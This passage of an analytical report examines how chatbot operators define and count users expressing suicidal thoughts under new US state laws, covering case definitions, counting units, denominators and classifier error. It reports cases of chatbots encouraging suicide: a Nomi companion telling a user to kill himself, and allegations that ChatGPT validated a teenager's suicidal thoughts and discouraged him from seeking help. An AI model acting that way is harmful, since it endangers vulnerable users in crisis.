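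Hanson doubts that operators can satisfy even the narrower duty. She knows of no scalable, universally validated method for predicting an individual's intent to self-harm outside clinical settings, and reports little consensus on which signals are most predictive. This is a strong objection to requiring prediction, but SB 243 only requires operators to recognise what a user has expressed. The Columbia scale would be a defensible basis for this, although researchers validated it as a set of questions put to a person, and software that only scans messages doesn't ask those questions.

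The operator could have its chatbot ask the questions, but California has made this harder with children. Adam's Law, a child-safety act that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, requires reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from "attempting to diagnose or treat" a child's mental health, with an exception for regulated medical devices. The text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 1119*, 2026) does not specify whether a screening question counts as an attempt to diagnose. The relevant section takes effect on 1 July 2027, the day California's reporting duty begins.

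Adam's Law does not change SB 243's trigger for referrals, but it adds a higher threshold for children. If there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, the operator must notify a linked parent or give the child streamlined access to a crisis line. Operators must also keep records if they know that a child has died or engaged in "serious self-harm" based on conversations with the chatbot. The act's list of definitions includes neither phrase, so operators now have three California thresholds to interpret.

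Like British guidelines, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) defines self-harm regardless of motive, as "intentional self-injury, with or without the intent to cause death". The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) had already used almost the same words. Neither definition mentions self-poisoning, which British guidelines name separately from injury. A court would probably treat poisoning as a form of injury, but if an operator copied the statute into its labelling instructions, its reviewers might disagree about whether poisoning counts.

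Washington's inclusion of eating disorders fits badly with its own definition of self-harm. An eating disorder is an illness, and a person who restricts food to lose weight usually does not intend an injury. Gluck points out that operators may struggle to tell harmful language from benign talk about health. Operators have a good reason to detect these users, since eating disorders can be fatal. But when operators add them to the same total as suicidal users, Washington's figure will not be comparable with Oregon's or California's. Adam's Law also mentions disordered eating, "as defined by widely adopted clinical standards", but only in a rule about what chatbots may encourage children to do.

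Oregon's trigger is "suicidal ideation or intent or self-harm ideation or intent". Gluck reads the addition of intent as possibly requiring operators to look for signals beyond expressions of distress. On the Columbia scale, however, intent is a more serious grade of ideation, so a user who intends suicide already meets the threshold for ideation. "Self-harm ideation" may well matter more, because it covers users who think about self-injury but have not done it. Oregon's wording also allows an operator to leave out a user who reports having injured herself yesterday but expresses no thought of doing it again, because she has described an act rather than ideation or intent. The Oregon Legislative Assembly presumably did not mean to exclude her.

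Assembly Member Gail Pellerin's AB 1988, a 2026 California bill, would have used a different definition. It covered any "credible crisis expression", meaning a user's statement that reasonably indicates an "intent or desire" to harm the user or others. Operators would have had to judge this from context, not from keywords alone. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), the first such statement would have triggered a warning with details of the 988 lifeline. A second within 72 hours would have suspended the chatbot's replies until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation.

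The bill's clear advantage for surveillance was that a person would have examined the more serious cases and recorded the basis for each decision. But it combined threats against other people with suicidal statements, and it might not have covered a user who only wished not to wake up. It also required "intent or desire", although its own findings describe moments of suicidal ideation as often marked by acute distress "rather than sustained or fixed intent". From 2028, operators would have reported detected crisis expressions to the Office of Suicide Prevention, which also receives the SB 243 counts. The office would then have held two sets of figures on the same users, based on different case definitions.

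The Assembly passed AB 1988, but it stalled in the Senate. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) lists three committee hearings in June, all of which Pellerin cancelled, the last on 26 June. The page listed no later action as of 3 July. The two-year session has since ended, and bills do not carry over into the next one, so AB 1988 appears to have died in committee.

### Eight messages under six rules

Crosby and colleagues' guide includes short vignettes that let readers test their understanding of the categories. The table adapts this exercise to chatbots by applying six rules to eight invented messages, taken at face value and without the rest of the conversation. The entries for the statutes and the bill are interpretations of their text, since no court or regulator has ruled on them.

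| Message | CDC | Columbia scale | California SB 243 | Washington HB 2225 | Oregon SB 1546 | AB 1988 (not enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Passive remark:** "I wouldn't mind not waking up tomorrow." | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Joke:** "If this meeting runs over again, I'll die." | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Fiction:** "Write a scene where my detective thinks about ending his life." | No | No | No | No | No | No |
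| **Past attempt:** "I tried to end my life at 19. I'm doing well now." | Yes, as a past attempt | Yes, as a past attempt | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| **Worry about a friend:** "My friend says she wants to die. How do I help?" | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Academic question:** "Why are suicide rates higher in rural areas?" | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Restrictive eating:** "I'm skipping meals again because I hate my body." | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No |
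| **Stated plan:** "I've decided to end my life on Friday, and I know how." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the stated plan qualifies under every rule. From these eight messages, a California operator could report one to four cases, a Washington operator two to four, and an Oregon operator one to three, depending on how each resolved the unclear entries. None of them would have made a detection error, because the statutes permit each reading.

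The passive remark probably matters most in practice. The Columbia scale includes it as the lowest grade of ideation, but the CDC's phrase "thinking about, considering, or planning for suicide" does not clearly cover a wish to be dead. Hanson also reports that language models handle this kind of statement inconsistently. A company could present this weakness as a choice of definition by saying that it counts only active ideation, and outsiders would have trouble telling the two apart.

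The rules agree on the joke and the fiction, but software can easily misclassify them. A keyword search of chat logs would probably pick up the detective, the meeting and the rural suicide rates. Keyword searches are also common in hospital surveillance, and Barczyk, Piper and colleagues compared one with a full review of medical records under a standard classification in *Youth suicide attempt nomenclature used in two central Texas hospitals*. Context helps but doesn't always settle the matter, because companion chatbots often play characters, and a user who is ashamed of his thoughts may give them to a character of his own.

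The user who wrote about a friend is not suicidal, but a good service would probably give her the number of a crisis line anyway. California's report covers notifications issued "pursuant to Section 22602", the section with the referral duty. A friend's suicidal thoughts do not trigger that duty, so an operator might reasonably leave this referral out. Washington's report covers all "crisis referral notifications issued to users", so the operator should probably count the same referral there.

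### What the user wrote, what the user did and what the chatbot said

Every message in the table is an expression, which can show that a user wrote about a plan or an injury but not that the plan or injury exists. The New York State Senate's *Section 1701* (2025) is worded carefully on this point, requiring operators to detect "user expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm". A company that reported "incidents of self-harm" based on such expressions would be claiming more than it knows.

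Expressions and acts therefore need separate records. If a user writes that she injured herself last night, the operator can record a reported act and mark its intent as suicidal, non-suicidal or undetermined. The operator needs evidence from outside the conversation to record the act as confirmed, and after a death, a coroner or medical examiner determines intent. Unconfirmed reports still have some value because they may describe acts that no hospital has on file. Crosby and colleagues cite research in which more than half of the people who engaged in suicidal behaviour never sought health services, and some of them may have told a chatbot.

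Neither record covers the chatbot's own conduct. The CDC and Columbia definitions describe a person's thoughts and acts, because their authors had no reason to classify the replies of a machine. In many of the lawsuits against chatbot companies, the replies are the alleged cause of harm. They need at least four labels:

- **Encouragement:** the chatbot endorses or praises the wish to die or self-harm, urges the user on, or discourages the user from seeking help.
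- **Harmful information:** the chatbot gives practical details that would make an act easier. Facts about warning signs or treatment do not belong here.
- **Refusal:** the chatbot declines to discuss the subject or carry out a request.
- **Support:** the chatbot responds to the user's distress, asks about safety or points to help.

One reply can fit several labels. For example, a chatbot might refuse a request for harmful details and then offer support, which is probably what most clinicians would want. Refusing without offering support avoids adding to the danger but could leave a user in crisis with nobody to turn to.

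The three state statutes regulate chatbot replies about self-harm in different terms. Oregon requires operators to prevent content that encourages suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. Washington's rule covers content that encourages self-harm or describes how to commit it. California's reporting section calls for protocols that prohibit a response "about suicidal ideation or actions", which, read literally, would forbid a chatbot from asking distressed users whether they are safe. None of the three states requires operators to count violations.

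A chatbot can encourage suicide even when the user has expressed nothing suicidal. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a January 2025 case in which a Nomi AI companion told Al Nowatzki, a podcast host, to kill himself. When he reported the conversation, a company representative said that Nomi did not want to "censor" the bot. A system that looks for suicidal users might have missed that exchange, because the chatbot wrote the dangerous message.

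A company could also count many referrals from conversations that included harmful replies. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025, alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. OpenAI responded in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both statements could be true. If each of those directions had counted as a referral notification, his conversations would have added more than 100 to the company's total, but the total would not have shown the replies that his family blames for his death.

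## Messages, conversations, people and episodes

If OpenAI counted users instead of notices, Adam Raine would add one to its yearly total rather than more than 100. An operator therefore has to choose a unit as well as a case definition, and anyone who wants a rate also needs a denominator. The choice of unit or denominator can change the published figure as much as the case definition does.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

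The best-known figures on suicidal chatbot users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of active users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that about 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

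These two percentages are not directly comparable. The user estimate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message estimate also includes hints and suicidal thoughts without a plan. A user who writes that she can't see the point of going on might be counted in the message estimate but not the user estimate. The units also differ, so someone who sends one explicit message and 500 about recipes counts fully as a user but hardly affects the share of messages.

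OpenAI's two estimates reveal little about each other, because its post gives neither the overlap between them nor the number of messages per user. Suppose 100,000 users send 50 messages each in a week, or 5 million in total. OpenAI's percentages would give 150 users and 2,500 messages. If all the messages came from those 150 users, they sent about 17 each. If half came from other people, whose messages were too vague or too mild for the user estimate, the 150 sent about eight each.

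OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis and warned that they might "change materially" as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour changed. It explained that such conversations are rare, so small differences in measurement can greatly affect the result. It added that later measurements might not be comparable. A lower percentage next year may therefore not mean that fewer users are suicidal.

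The post gives only percentages. Journalists calculated the number of people by multiplying 0.15 per cent by the 800 million weekly users that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced earlier that month, which gives 1.2 million. The IET, a British engineering institution, wrote cautiously that the estimates "could equate to over a million people in a typical week". ABC7 News used a looser headline, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. Many people talk to a chatbot about suicide because they are worried about a friend or writing an essay, so the number who discuss the subject is probably well above 1.2 million.

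Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* refers to "millions of people" whose messages suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. OpenAI put each group at 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, so the two could total 2.4 million. But OpenAI noted that its categories overlap. If these two overlapped completely, the total would be 1.2 million, so "millions" is accurate only if the overlap is fairly small.

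ABC7 News also reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis resources 9 per cent of the time. That figure seems to come from a test in which OpenAI's model complied with the company's guidelines in 91 per cent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. Those guidelines cover more than referrals to crisis resources. OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad replies and cautioned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use, but ABC7 News presented the 9 per cent as the rate in ordinary use.

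Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would also give the wrong number of people. The result, 62.4 million, would be a count of user-weeks, so someone who wrote about suicide in ten different weeks would be counted ten times. The number of people in the year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people appeared every week, to 62.4 million, if nobody appeared twice. At an average of four weeks per person, it would be 15.6 million. The weekly share of 0.15 per cent would not be right for a year either, because more people use ChatGPT at least once in a year than in any single week. OpenAI could avoid the guesswork by counting each account once over the whole year.

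### What other companies' figures count

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published figures on how well its models respond but not on how many users are in crisis. *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes software that scans conversations and shows a banner with crisis resources when it detects possible suicidal ideation. The software is also designed to flag fictional scenarios centred on suicide, so a novelist may see the banner too. A count of banners would therefore include some users whom OpenAI's estimate is meant to leave out.

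Even one notice is hard to define. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* says that support may appear in a banner or in Claude's reply, and may consist of helplines or a digital safety plan, a short plan that users write for themselves. If a banner and a reply give the same helpline number at the same time, an operator could count one referral or two. A safety plan on its own might not count under California's law, because it does not refer the user to a crisis service. Anthropic also has procedures for concerns raised by user reports or third parties, and staff might handle such a case without the user seeing a notice.

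In October 2026, OpenAI published figures on how long teenagers spend on ChatGPT. Fewer than 2 per cent of them use it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Google, Meta and Character.AI do not appear to have published a prevalence estimate like OpenAI's.

| Company | Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
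| OpenAI, 2025 | 0.15% | Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Users active in a given week |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 0.05% | Messages with explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent | All messages |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 91% | Conversations handled as OpenAI's guidelines require | Over 1,000 difficult test conversations |
| OpenAI, 2026, from Geo News | Under 2% | Teenagers who use ChatGPT for over three hours straight | Teenage users |
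| Anthropic | 98.6% | Appropriate replies by Claude Opus 4.5 | Single test messages that show clear risk |
| Anthropic | 86% | Appropriate handling by Claude Opus 4.5 | Longer test conversations |
| Anthropic | Under 10% | Conversations in which Claude resists a request | Coaching or counselling conversations |

Only OpenAI's first two figures concern how often users express suicidal thoughts. No two companies in the table have published the same measure, so the table can't be used to rank them.

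### Why hospitals count people as well as visits

Ireland set up the first national registry of self-harm seen in hospital emergency departments. Each year the registry reports both the number of presentations, meaning hospital visits after self-harm, and the number of people who made them. *National Self-Harm Registry Ireland Annual Report 2024* (Joyce, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) estimates 12,621 presentations by 9,436 people in 2024. The report scaled these totals up from 10,532 recorded presentations by 7,940 people because four hospitals supplied no data that year.

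The choice between them can reverse a trend. The registry's figures for 2010 and 2024 give three different answers to whether self-harm has become more common:

| | 2010 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentations | 12,337 | 12,621 | +2% |
| People | 9,887 | 9,436 | −5% |
| People per 100,000 population, adjusted for age | 223 | 181 | −19% |

Hospitals handled slightly more presentations, from fewer people. The rate fell more than the number of people did, mainly because Ireland's population grew. A health minister assessing whether the risk to the public has changed should use the rate, while a hospital manager planning staff rotas needs the number of presentations.

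There are more presentations than people because some patients return many times. In 2024, 147 people, or 2 per cent of patients, came to hospital at least five times each and accounted for 12 per cent of recorded presentations. If each of them had come only once, presentations would have fallen by about a tenth, while the number of people would not have changed. A small group of heavy users could affect a chatbot's referral count in the same way, and probably more strongly, because sending another message takes far less effort than going to hospital.

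Registries also need a rule for when one episode ends and another begins. If a patient arrives twice on the same calendar day, the Irish registry records them only once, since the second visit is often a transfer between hospitals or a return after walking out. A Finnish study, *Suicidal acts and thoughts among persons with psychotic disorders*, combined overlapping periods of care into one episode, from the first arrival to the last discharge.

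The Multicentre Study of Self-harm in England collects data from hospitals in Oxford, Manchester and Derby. *Self-harm in women in midlife* (Clements, Bickley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study's records for 2003 to 2016 include 51,036 presentations by 25,610 women, or about two each. For annual rates, the paper counted only each woman's first presentation in a calendar year. *Spatial patterning and correlates of self-harm in Manchester, England* counted only each person's first presentation in the whole period from 2003 to 2013, because repeated visits by one person could inflate the rate for their neighbourhood. A woman who went to a Manchester hospital for self-harm once in 2004 and twice in 2007 would count as three presentations, as two cases under the calendar-year rule, or as one case under the whole-period rule.

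The share of visits that are repeats depends on how far back researchers look. *Cost of acute hospital treatment and initial aftercare for hospital-presenting self-harm*, which checked each patient's record back to 2007, found that 47 per cent of Irish visits in 2018 and 2019 were repeats. The registry's totals for the same two years imply a share of only about 22 per cent if a visit counts as a repeat only when the patient had an earlier one in the same calendar year.

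The meaning of "repeat" can also vary. *Suicide risk following ED presentation with self-harm varies by hospital* covers 64,350 episodes by 30,011 people in Northern Ireland and classes 69 per cent of the episodes as repeats. Each person had a first episode in the period, so at most 53 per cent of the episodes can have been second or later visits. The 69 per cent probably includes the first episodes of people who came more than once.

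### One user, five counts

Suppose a chatbot user has two crises in a year. In March, she writes about suicide in four conversations, on the 3rd, 4th, 6th and 11th. She recovers, but has another crisis in October and writes about it in two conversations, on the 20th and 21st. Altogether she sends 40 messages about suicide, and the operator shows her nine notices.

| Unit | Count | Question it helps to answer |
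|---|---|---|
| Messages | 40 | How much suicidal content did the system handle? |
| Notices | 9 | How often did the operator show a referral? |
| Conversations | 6 | In how many sessions did the subject arise? |
| Episodes | 2 | How many separate crises did users have? |
| People | 1 | How many users were affected? |

All five counts are correct. The state laws require operators to report notices, so she would add nine to her operator's report. If 40 people on another service each sent one message about suicide and saw one notice, that service would have the same message count, 40, but it would have had 40 people in crisis instead of one.

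The episode count depends on the operator's rule for when an episode ends. The table assumes that an episode ends after seven days without a message about suicide, so March counts as one episode. If one day without such a message were enough, March would contain three episodes and the year would contain four. Clinicians have no agreed interval for chat logs, and a user's silence may mean that she has recovered, changed apps or come to harm. If an operator states its rule and keeps to it, readers can at least compare its figures from year to year.

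A single report can also mix units. Under Colorado's draft rules, operators would report the number of referrals alongside the total number of conversations. Dividing the first by the second would not give the share of conversations with a crisis, because one conversation can include several notices. This user had nine notices in six conversations, which would give 150 per cent. To show the share, the operator would have to report how many conversations included at least one notice.

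Repetition also makes a count look more precise than it is. Joyce and colleagues calculate the usual margin of error for a count of events as plus or minus twice its square root, so 25 presentations give a range of 15 to 35. They caution that the method treats events as independent, which repeated self-harm by one person may not be. The same formula gives a range of roughly 27 to 53 for 40 messages, which would be reasonable if 40 unconnected people had each sent one but is close to meaningless if one person sent them all.

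### Choosing what to divide by

Suppose a service has 10 million registered accounts, of which 4 million are used at least once during the year and 2 million in a typical month. If 3,000 users express suicidal thoughts during the year, the rate is 30 per 100,000 registered accounts, 75 per 100,000 accounts active in the year, or 150 per 100,000 monthly active accounts. The first rate understates the problem because registered accounts include people who left long ago. The monthly rate overstates it because it divides a year of cases by a month of users. For a yearly count of people, the natural denominator is the number of accounts active during the same year.

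Under Colorado's draft, companies would report monthly active users, but only in five size bands. The bands are enough to distinguish small companies from large ones, but not to calculate a rate. A service with 11 million users and one with 800 million would both fall into the top band.

Operators should report hours of use alongside the number of users, not in place of it. Hours seem a fairer measure of exposure, since someone who talks to a chatbot all evening has more chance to mention suicide than someone who asks it one question, but rates per hour can mislead badly. Suppose two services each have a million users, of whom 2,000 express suicidal thoughts in a year. Users average 15 minutes a day on the first service and two hours a day on the second. Both have a rate of 0.2 per cent of users, but the first has about 22 such users per million hours and the second has fewer than three.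 The second looks eight times safer only because people spend longer on it. If long sessions are a sign of distress, or contribute to it, dividing by hours would hide the problem.

Self-harm rates also vary with age. In Ireland in 2024, 652 in every 100,000 girls and women aged 15 to 19 went to hospital after self-harm, compared with 181 in every 100,000 people in the whole population. A chatbot popular with teenage girls could therefore have a high rate of suicidal users without being any worse than its rivals. The Irish registry adjusts for age by calculating a rate for each five-year age group and weighting the rates to match a standard European population. Operators rarely know users' ages that exactly, but they could at least separate adults from minors.

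Even the division between adults and minors is partly an estimate. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, says that ChatGPT's teen mode switches on when users give an age under 18 or when OpenAI's system judges that they may be under 18. Each time OpenAI adjusts that system, some users will move from the adult group to the minor group although their ages have not changed. Anthropic requires users to be 18 or over and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors, so it would presumably report very few minors in crisis, however many teenagers use Claude without revealing their age.

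### Accounts, several services and state borders

Operators count accounts, which do not always correspond to individual people, because families share accounts and some people have several. An account can also appear to belong to someone in distress when it is only a test. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, created more than ten test accounts to check whether ChatGPT alerts parents when teenagers discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. According to 凤凰网, it found that alerts often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that many of the tests had probably ended before the parental controls took effect. Unless OpenAI removed those accounts from its data, its statistics could include each one as a teenager in crisis.

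Someone might also count alerts to parents. OpenAI sends these for signs of potential self-harm, and now also when it deactivates a linked teen account over threats of violence, so a single total of "alerts sent" would combine the two.

If someone in crisis confides in chatbots from three companies, she will appear in three reports, and a state that adds them together will count her three times. No operator can solve this problem alone. The Irish registry avoids it by turning each patient's name, sex and date of birth into a code, which lets it recognise the same person at different hospitals without storing her name. English researchers used National Health Service numbers in a similar way, but *Does Clinical Management Improve Outcomes following Self-Harm?* acknowledges that they could not see repeat visits to hospitals outside the study. Chatbot companies could in theory share codes too,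 but that would pass a list of suicidal people between technology firms, and a more accurate total seems far from enough to justify that. Researchers could roughly estimate the overlap by asking a sample of people which services they use.

Mixing figures from different locations causes a larger error that is easier to avoid. SB 243 does not specify whether operators should count only Californian users. Suppose a company has 50 million users, 6 million of them in California, and issues 50,000 notices worldwide, 6,000 of them to Californians. The correct rate is 100 notices per 100,000 users, both worldwide and in California. But if the company reports its worldwide total and a journalist divides it by the number of Californian users, the rate comes out at 833 per 100,000. If the company published the same worldwide total in California, Washington, Oregon and Colorado, anyone who added the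 four figures would count every notice four times.

### A precedent from car crashes

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has already published mandated counts without denominators. Since 2021, it has required named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving within set conditions, or "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays attentive. Companies must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the outcome was serious enough. The public can download the data and sort it by manufacturer.

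*Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA's data page, warns against comparing companies' crash totals. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so a manufacturer with more crashes may just have more cars that cover many more miles. Some cars automatically send detailed crash data to the manufacturer, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them. NHTSA points out that a company with better data may therefore report more crashes. One crash can also produce several reports, so the agency adds an incident number, where it has enough information, to let readers match them.

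The reporting rules for the two kinds of system differ too. In 2026, NHTSA expected about 5,400 initial reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,700 on Level 2 systems. The figure for automated driving is higher, even though Level 2 systems are in millions of cars, partly because companies have to report many minor crashes for automated driving systems that they do not have to report for Level 2. Counting only the more serious crashes reduces the automated driving figure to about 2,800, which still includes cases where a vehicle merely had to be towed away.

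The current version of the order, its third amendment, took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies must report the most serious crashes within five days and lesser ones involving automated driving systems monthly. NHTSA added a $1,000 damage threshold for some minor crashes and removed most duplicate reporting. These changes may be sensible, but they mean that a fall in reports after June 2025 does not necessarily reflect safer cars. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version dropped some required reports and did little about companies that underreport.

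In March 2026, NHTSA invited comments on renewing its reporting order, and some commenters asked it to collect mileage. NHTSA declined in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) because the order is an early-warning system for defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It said that adding mileage would change the order's focus and increase the burden on companies, and that investigators can still request mileage in individual cases. NHTSA left the order unchanged but plans to make it a permanent regulation.

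This is a reasonable defence for NHTSA, because it receives a separate report describing each crash and can investigate any that look suspicious. State offices will receive only a yearly total from each chatbot operator, with no individual cases to follow up. That total is of little use as an early warning, so its value depends much more on whether people can compare it with other totals. The argument about burden is also weaker for chatbots, because an operator can count its active accounts from its own records, while a car manufacturer may not know how far its customers drive.

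## Detection error and the reported number

Two operators could use the same case definition, unit and denominator and still report very different totals for identical users, because their detection software makes different mistakes. Since so many users are not suicidal, wrongly flagging even a tiny fraction of them can account for much of the total.

### From a message to a referral

Detection usually begins with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It gives each message or conversation a score, often between 0 and 1, that increases with the text's resemblance to suicidal language. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software flags any text that scores above it. The scores are not necessarily probabilities. A message that scores 0.7 on one company's classifier might score 0.4 on another's, so two companies with the same threshold may not be equally strict.

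A flag can trigger a referral notice directly, or the operator can first have a larger AI model or a human reviewer check the flag. A display rule then determines whether the notice appears.

The classifier behind Anthropic's crisis banner is a small AI model. Under the company's protocol, the system looks for users who may be at risk and for users who want to help someone else in distress. After a user sees the banner, it stays hidden for about two hours, according to Anthropic's help page. Someone who wrote about suicide from 7 to 10 p.m. would see it about twice, no matter how many of their messages the classifier flagged.

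OpenAI, by contrast, trained ChatGPT itself to direct people to a hotline when they express suicidal intent (*Helping people when they need it most*, 2025). These referrals are part of ordinary replies, so OpenAI would probably need another program to search the replies for hotline details and count them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for more serious cases, which can alert a friend or relative whom the user has nominated. Automated monitoring flags a conversation, and trained staff read it before any alert goes out. OpenAI describes no such review for hotline referrals, so a count of alerts would probably contain a smaller share of false alarms than a count of referrals.

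Companies that build on someone else's model may have to decide whether to use a classifier. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, note that Meta offers developers a safety model with an optional category for suicide and self-harm. They also distinguish systems that look at one message from those that look at a whole conversation or several sessions. "I can't do this any more" could be about homework, but it means something else after an hour of messages about feeling like a burden.

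### False alarms when cases are rare

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 2,000 express suicidal thoughts during the year. Its detection software has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99.9 per cent, both measured per user. It correctly flags 1,800 of the 2,000 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 998,000, or 998 users. Of the 2,798 flagged users, 1,800 are flagged correctly, which gives a positive predictive value of 64 per cent. More than a third of the flags are wrong, even though the software flags only one in a thousand of the users who express no suicidal thoughts.

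If specificity is 99 per cent instead, false flags rise to 9,980 and the total to 11,780, while the positive predictive value falls to 15 per cent. The reported number more than quadruples, although it still includes the same 1,800 suicidal users.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote to its prevalence estimates. It calls positive predictive value "precision" and sensitivity "recall", and writes that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

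When software judges each message separately, the risk of a false flag grows with the number of messages a user sends. If the software wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, a user who sends 500 harmless messages in a year has about a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). Among 998,000 such users, nearly 49,000 would be wrongly flagged. The real figure would probably be lower, because false flags tend to fall repeatedly on the same people, such as crime writers. But a company that advertised "99.99 per cent specificity" per message could have a specificity of about 95 per cent per user.

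Published test results can hide this problem if the test set contains a much higher proportion of suicidal text than real traffic. *Computational methods for the identification of suicidal ideation*, a 2026 review, reports that researchers commonly use synthetic data to balance their datasets. Balancing helps a classifier learn, but if half the test messages are suicidal, software with 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity will have a positive predictive value of 99 per cent, whereas on the million-user service it would be 15 per cent.

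### How a new setting changes the total

Lowering a classifier's threshold flags more suicidal users, but also more users who are not suicidal. The table shows results for the same million users at three invented but plausible settings of one classifier.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Total | Positive predictive value | Suicidal users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
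| 0.3 | 97% | 99% | 1,940 | 9,980 | 11,920 | 16% | 60 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 99.9% | 1,800 | 998 | 2,798 | 64% | 200 |
| 0.8 | 70% | 99.99% | 1,400 | 100 | 1,500 | 93% | 600 |

The highest total is almost eight times the lowest. None of the three matches the true number of suicidal users, which is 2,000, and a reader who saw only the totals could not tell which was closest.

Having reviewers check the flags also changes the count. If, at the middle setting, they confirm 95 per cent of the true flags and 20 per cent of the false ones, the total falls from 2,798 to 1,910 and the positive predictive value rises to 90 per cent. But reviewers see only what the classifier flagged, so they can't recover the 200 users it missed, and they wrongly dismiss another 90.

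Replacing the model or rewriting its instructions can change the total even if the threshold stays at 0.5, because either change may alter how the model scores the same messages. In a 2026 study, *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to find suicidal language in what teenagers typed on their phones. Given instructions without examples, the model did not separate suicidal language well from signs of depression or anxiety, so the researchers used instructions with eight labelled examples. A company that made the same improvement halfway through a year could see its count drop without any change in its users.

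Operators do adjust their detection systems. Anthropic's protocol describes regularly evaluating and updating its systems. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it had failed to block some harmful content because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. Those thresholds governed blocking, not referrals, but a similar adjustment to a referral system would raise the yearly count from the day it took effect.

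### Correcting for known errors

If an operator knows its software's error rates, it can estimate the true number of cases from the number of flags. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have a disease, and gave a correction. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) derives the correction in a few lines.

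Call the true share of users who express suicidal thoughts *p* and the flagged share *q*. The flagged users consist of true cases that the software detected and non-cases that it wrongly flagged:

*q* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in *p* gives:

*q* = *p* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting (1 − specificity) from both sides and dividing by the bracket leaves the true share on its own:

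**true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

The operator in the first example flagged 2,798 of 1,000,000 users, an apparent prevalence of 0.2798 per cent. With the correct error rates, the formula gives (0.002798 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.001798 ÷ 0.899 = 0.002. This is 0.2 per cent, or 2,000 users, which matches the true number.

Suppose the operator assumes a specificity of 99.8 per cent, which is a tenth of a percentage point too low. The formula then gives 0.000798 ÷ 0.898, or about 0.09 per cent, which misses more than half of the suicidal users. An assumed specificity of 99.7 per cent produces a negative number of suicidal users. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible result like this means the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed data. But a smaller error can go unnoticed, because it produces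 a plausible estimate such as 0.09 per cent.

A mistake about sensitivity changes the estimate much less. If the operator assumed 80 per cent instead of 90, it would estimate 0.225 per cent instead of 0.2. Specificity matters more because it applies to the 998,000 users who are not cases. It is also hard to measure precisely. Among 1,000 users who are not suicidal, software with 99.9 per cent specificity would wrongly flag one on average and software with 99.8 per cent would flag two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

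Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 per cent, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The test's error rates came from a separate study that included only 32 women without HIV, one of whom had tested positive, so the estimated specificity was 96.9 per cent. Correcting for these error rates cut the estimated prevalence to 2.4 per cent, with a larger standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from estimating specificity from only 32 women.

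The authors also stress that error rates must be transportable, meaning that they hold for the people to whom the researcher applies them. A classifier that rarely flags requests for recipes and computer code by mistake may often wrongly flag conversations on an app where users role-play tragic love stories. An operator therefore could not safely use a specificity measured at another company, or even on another of its own products.

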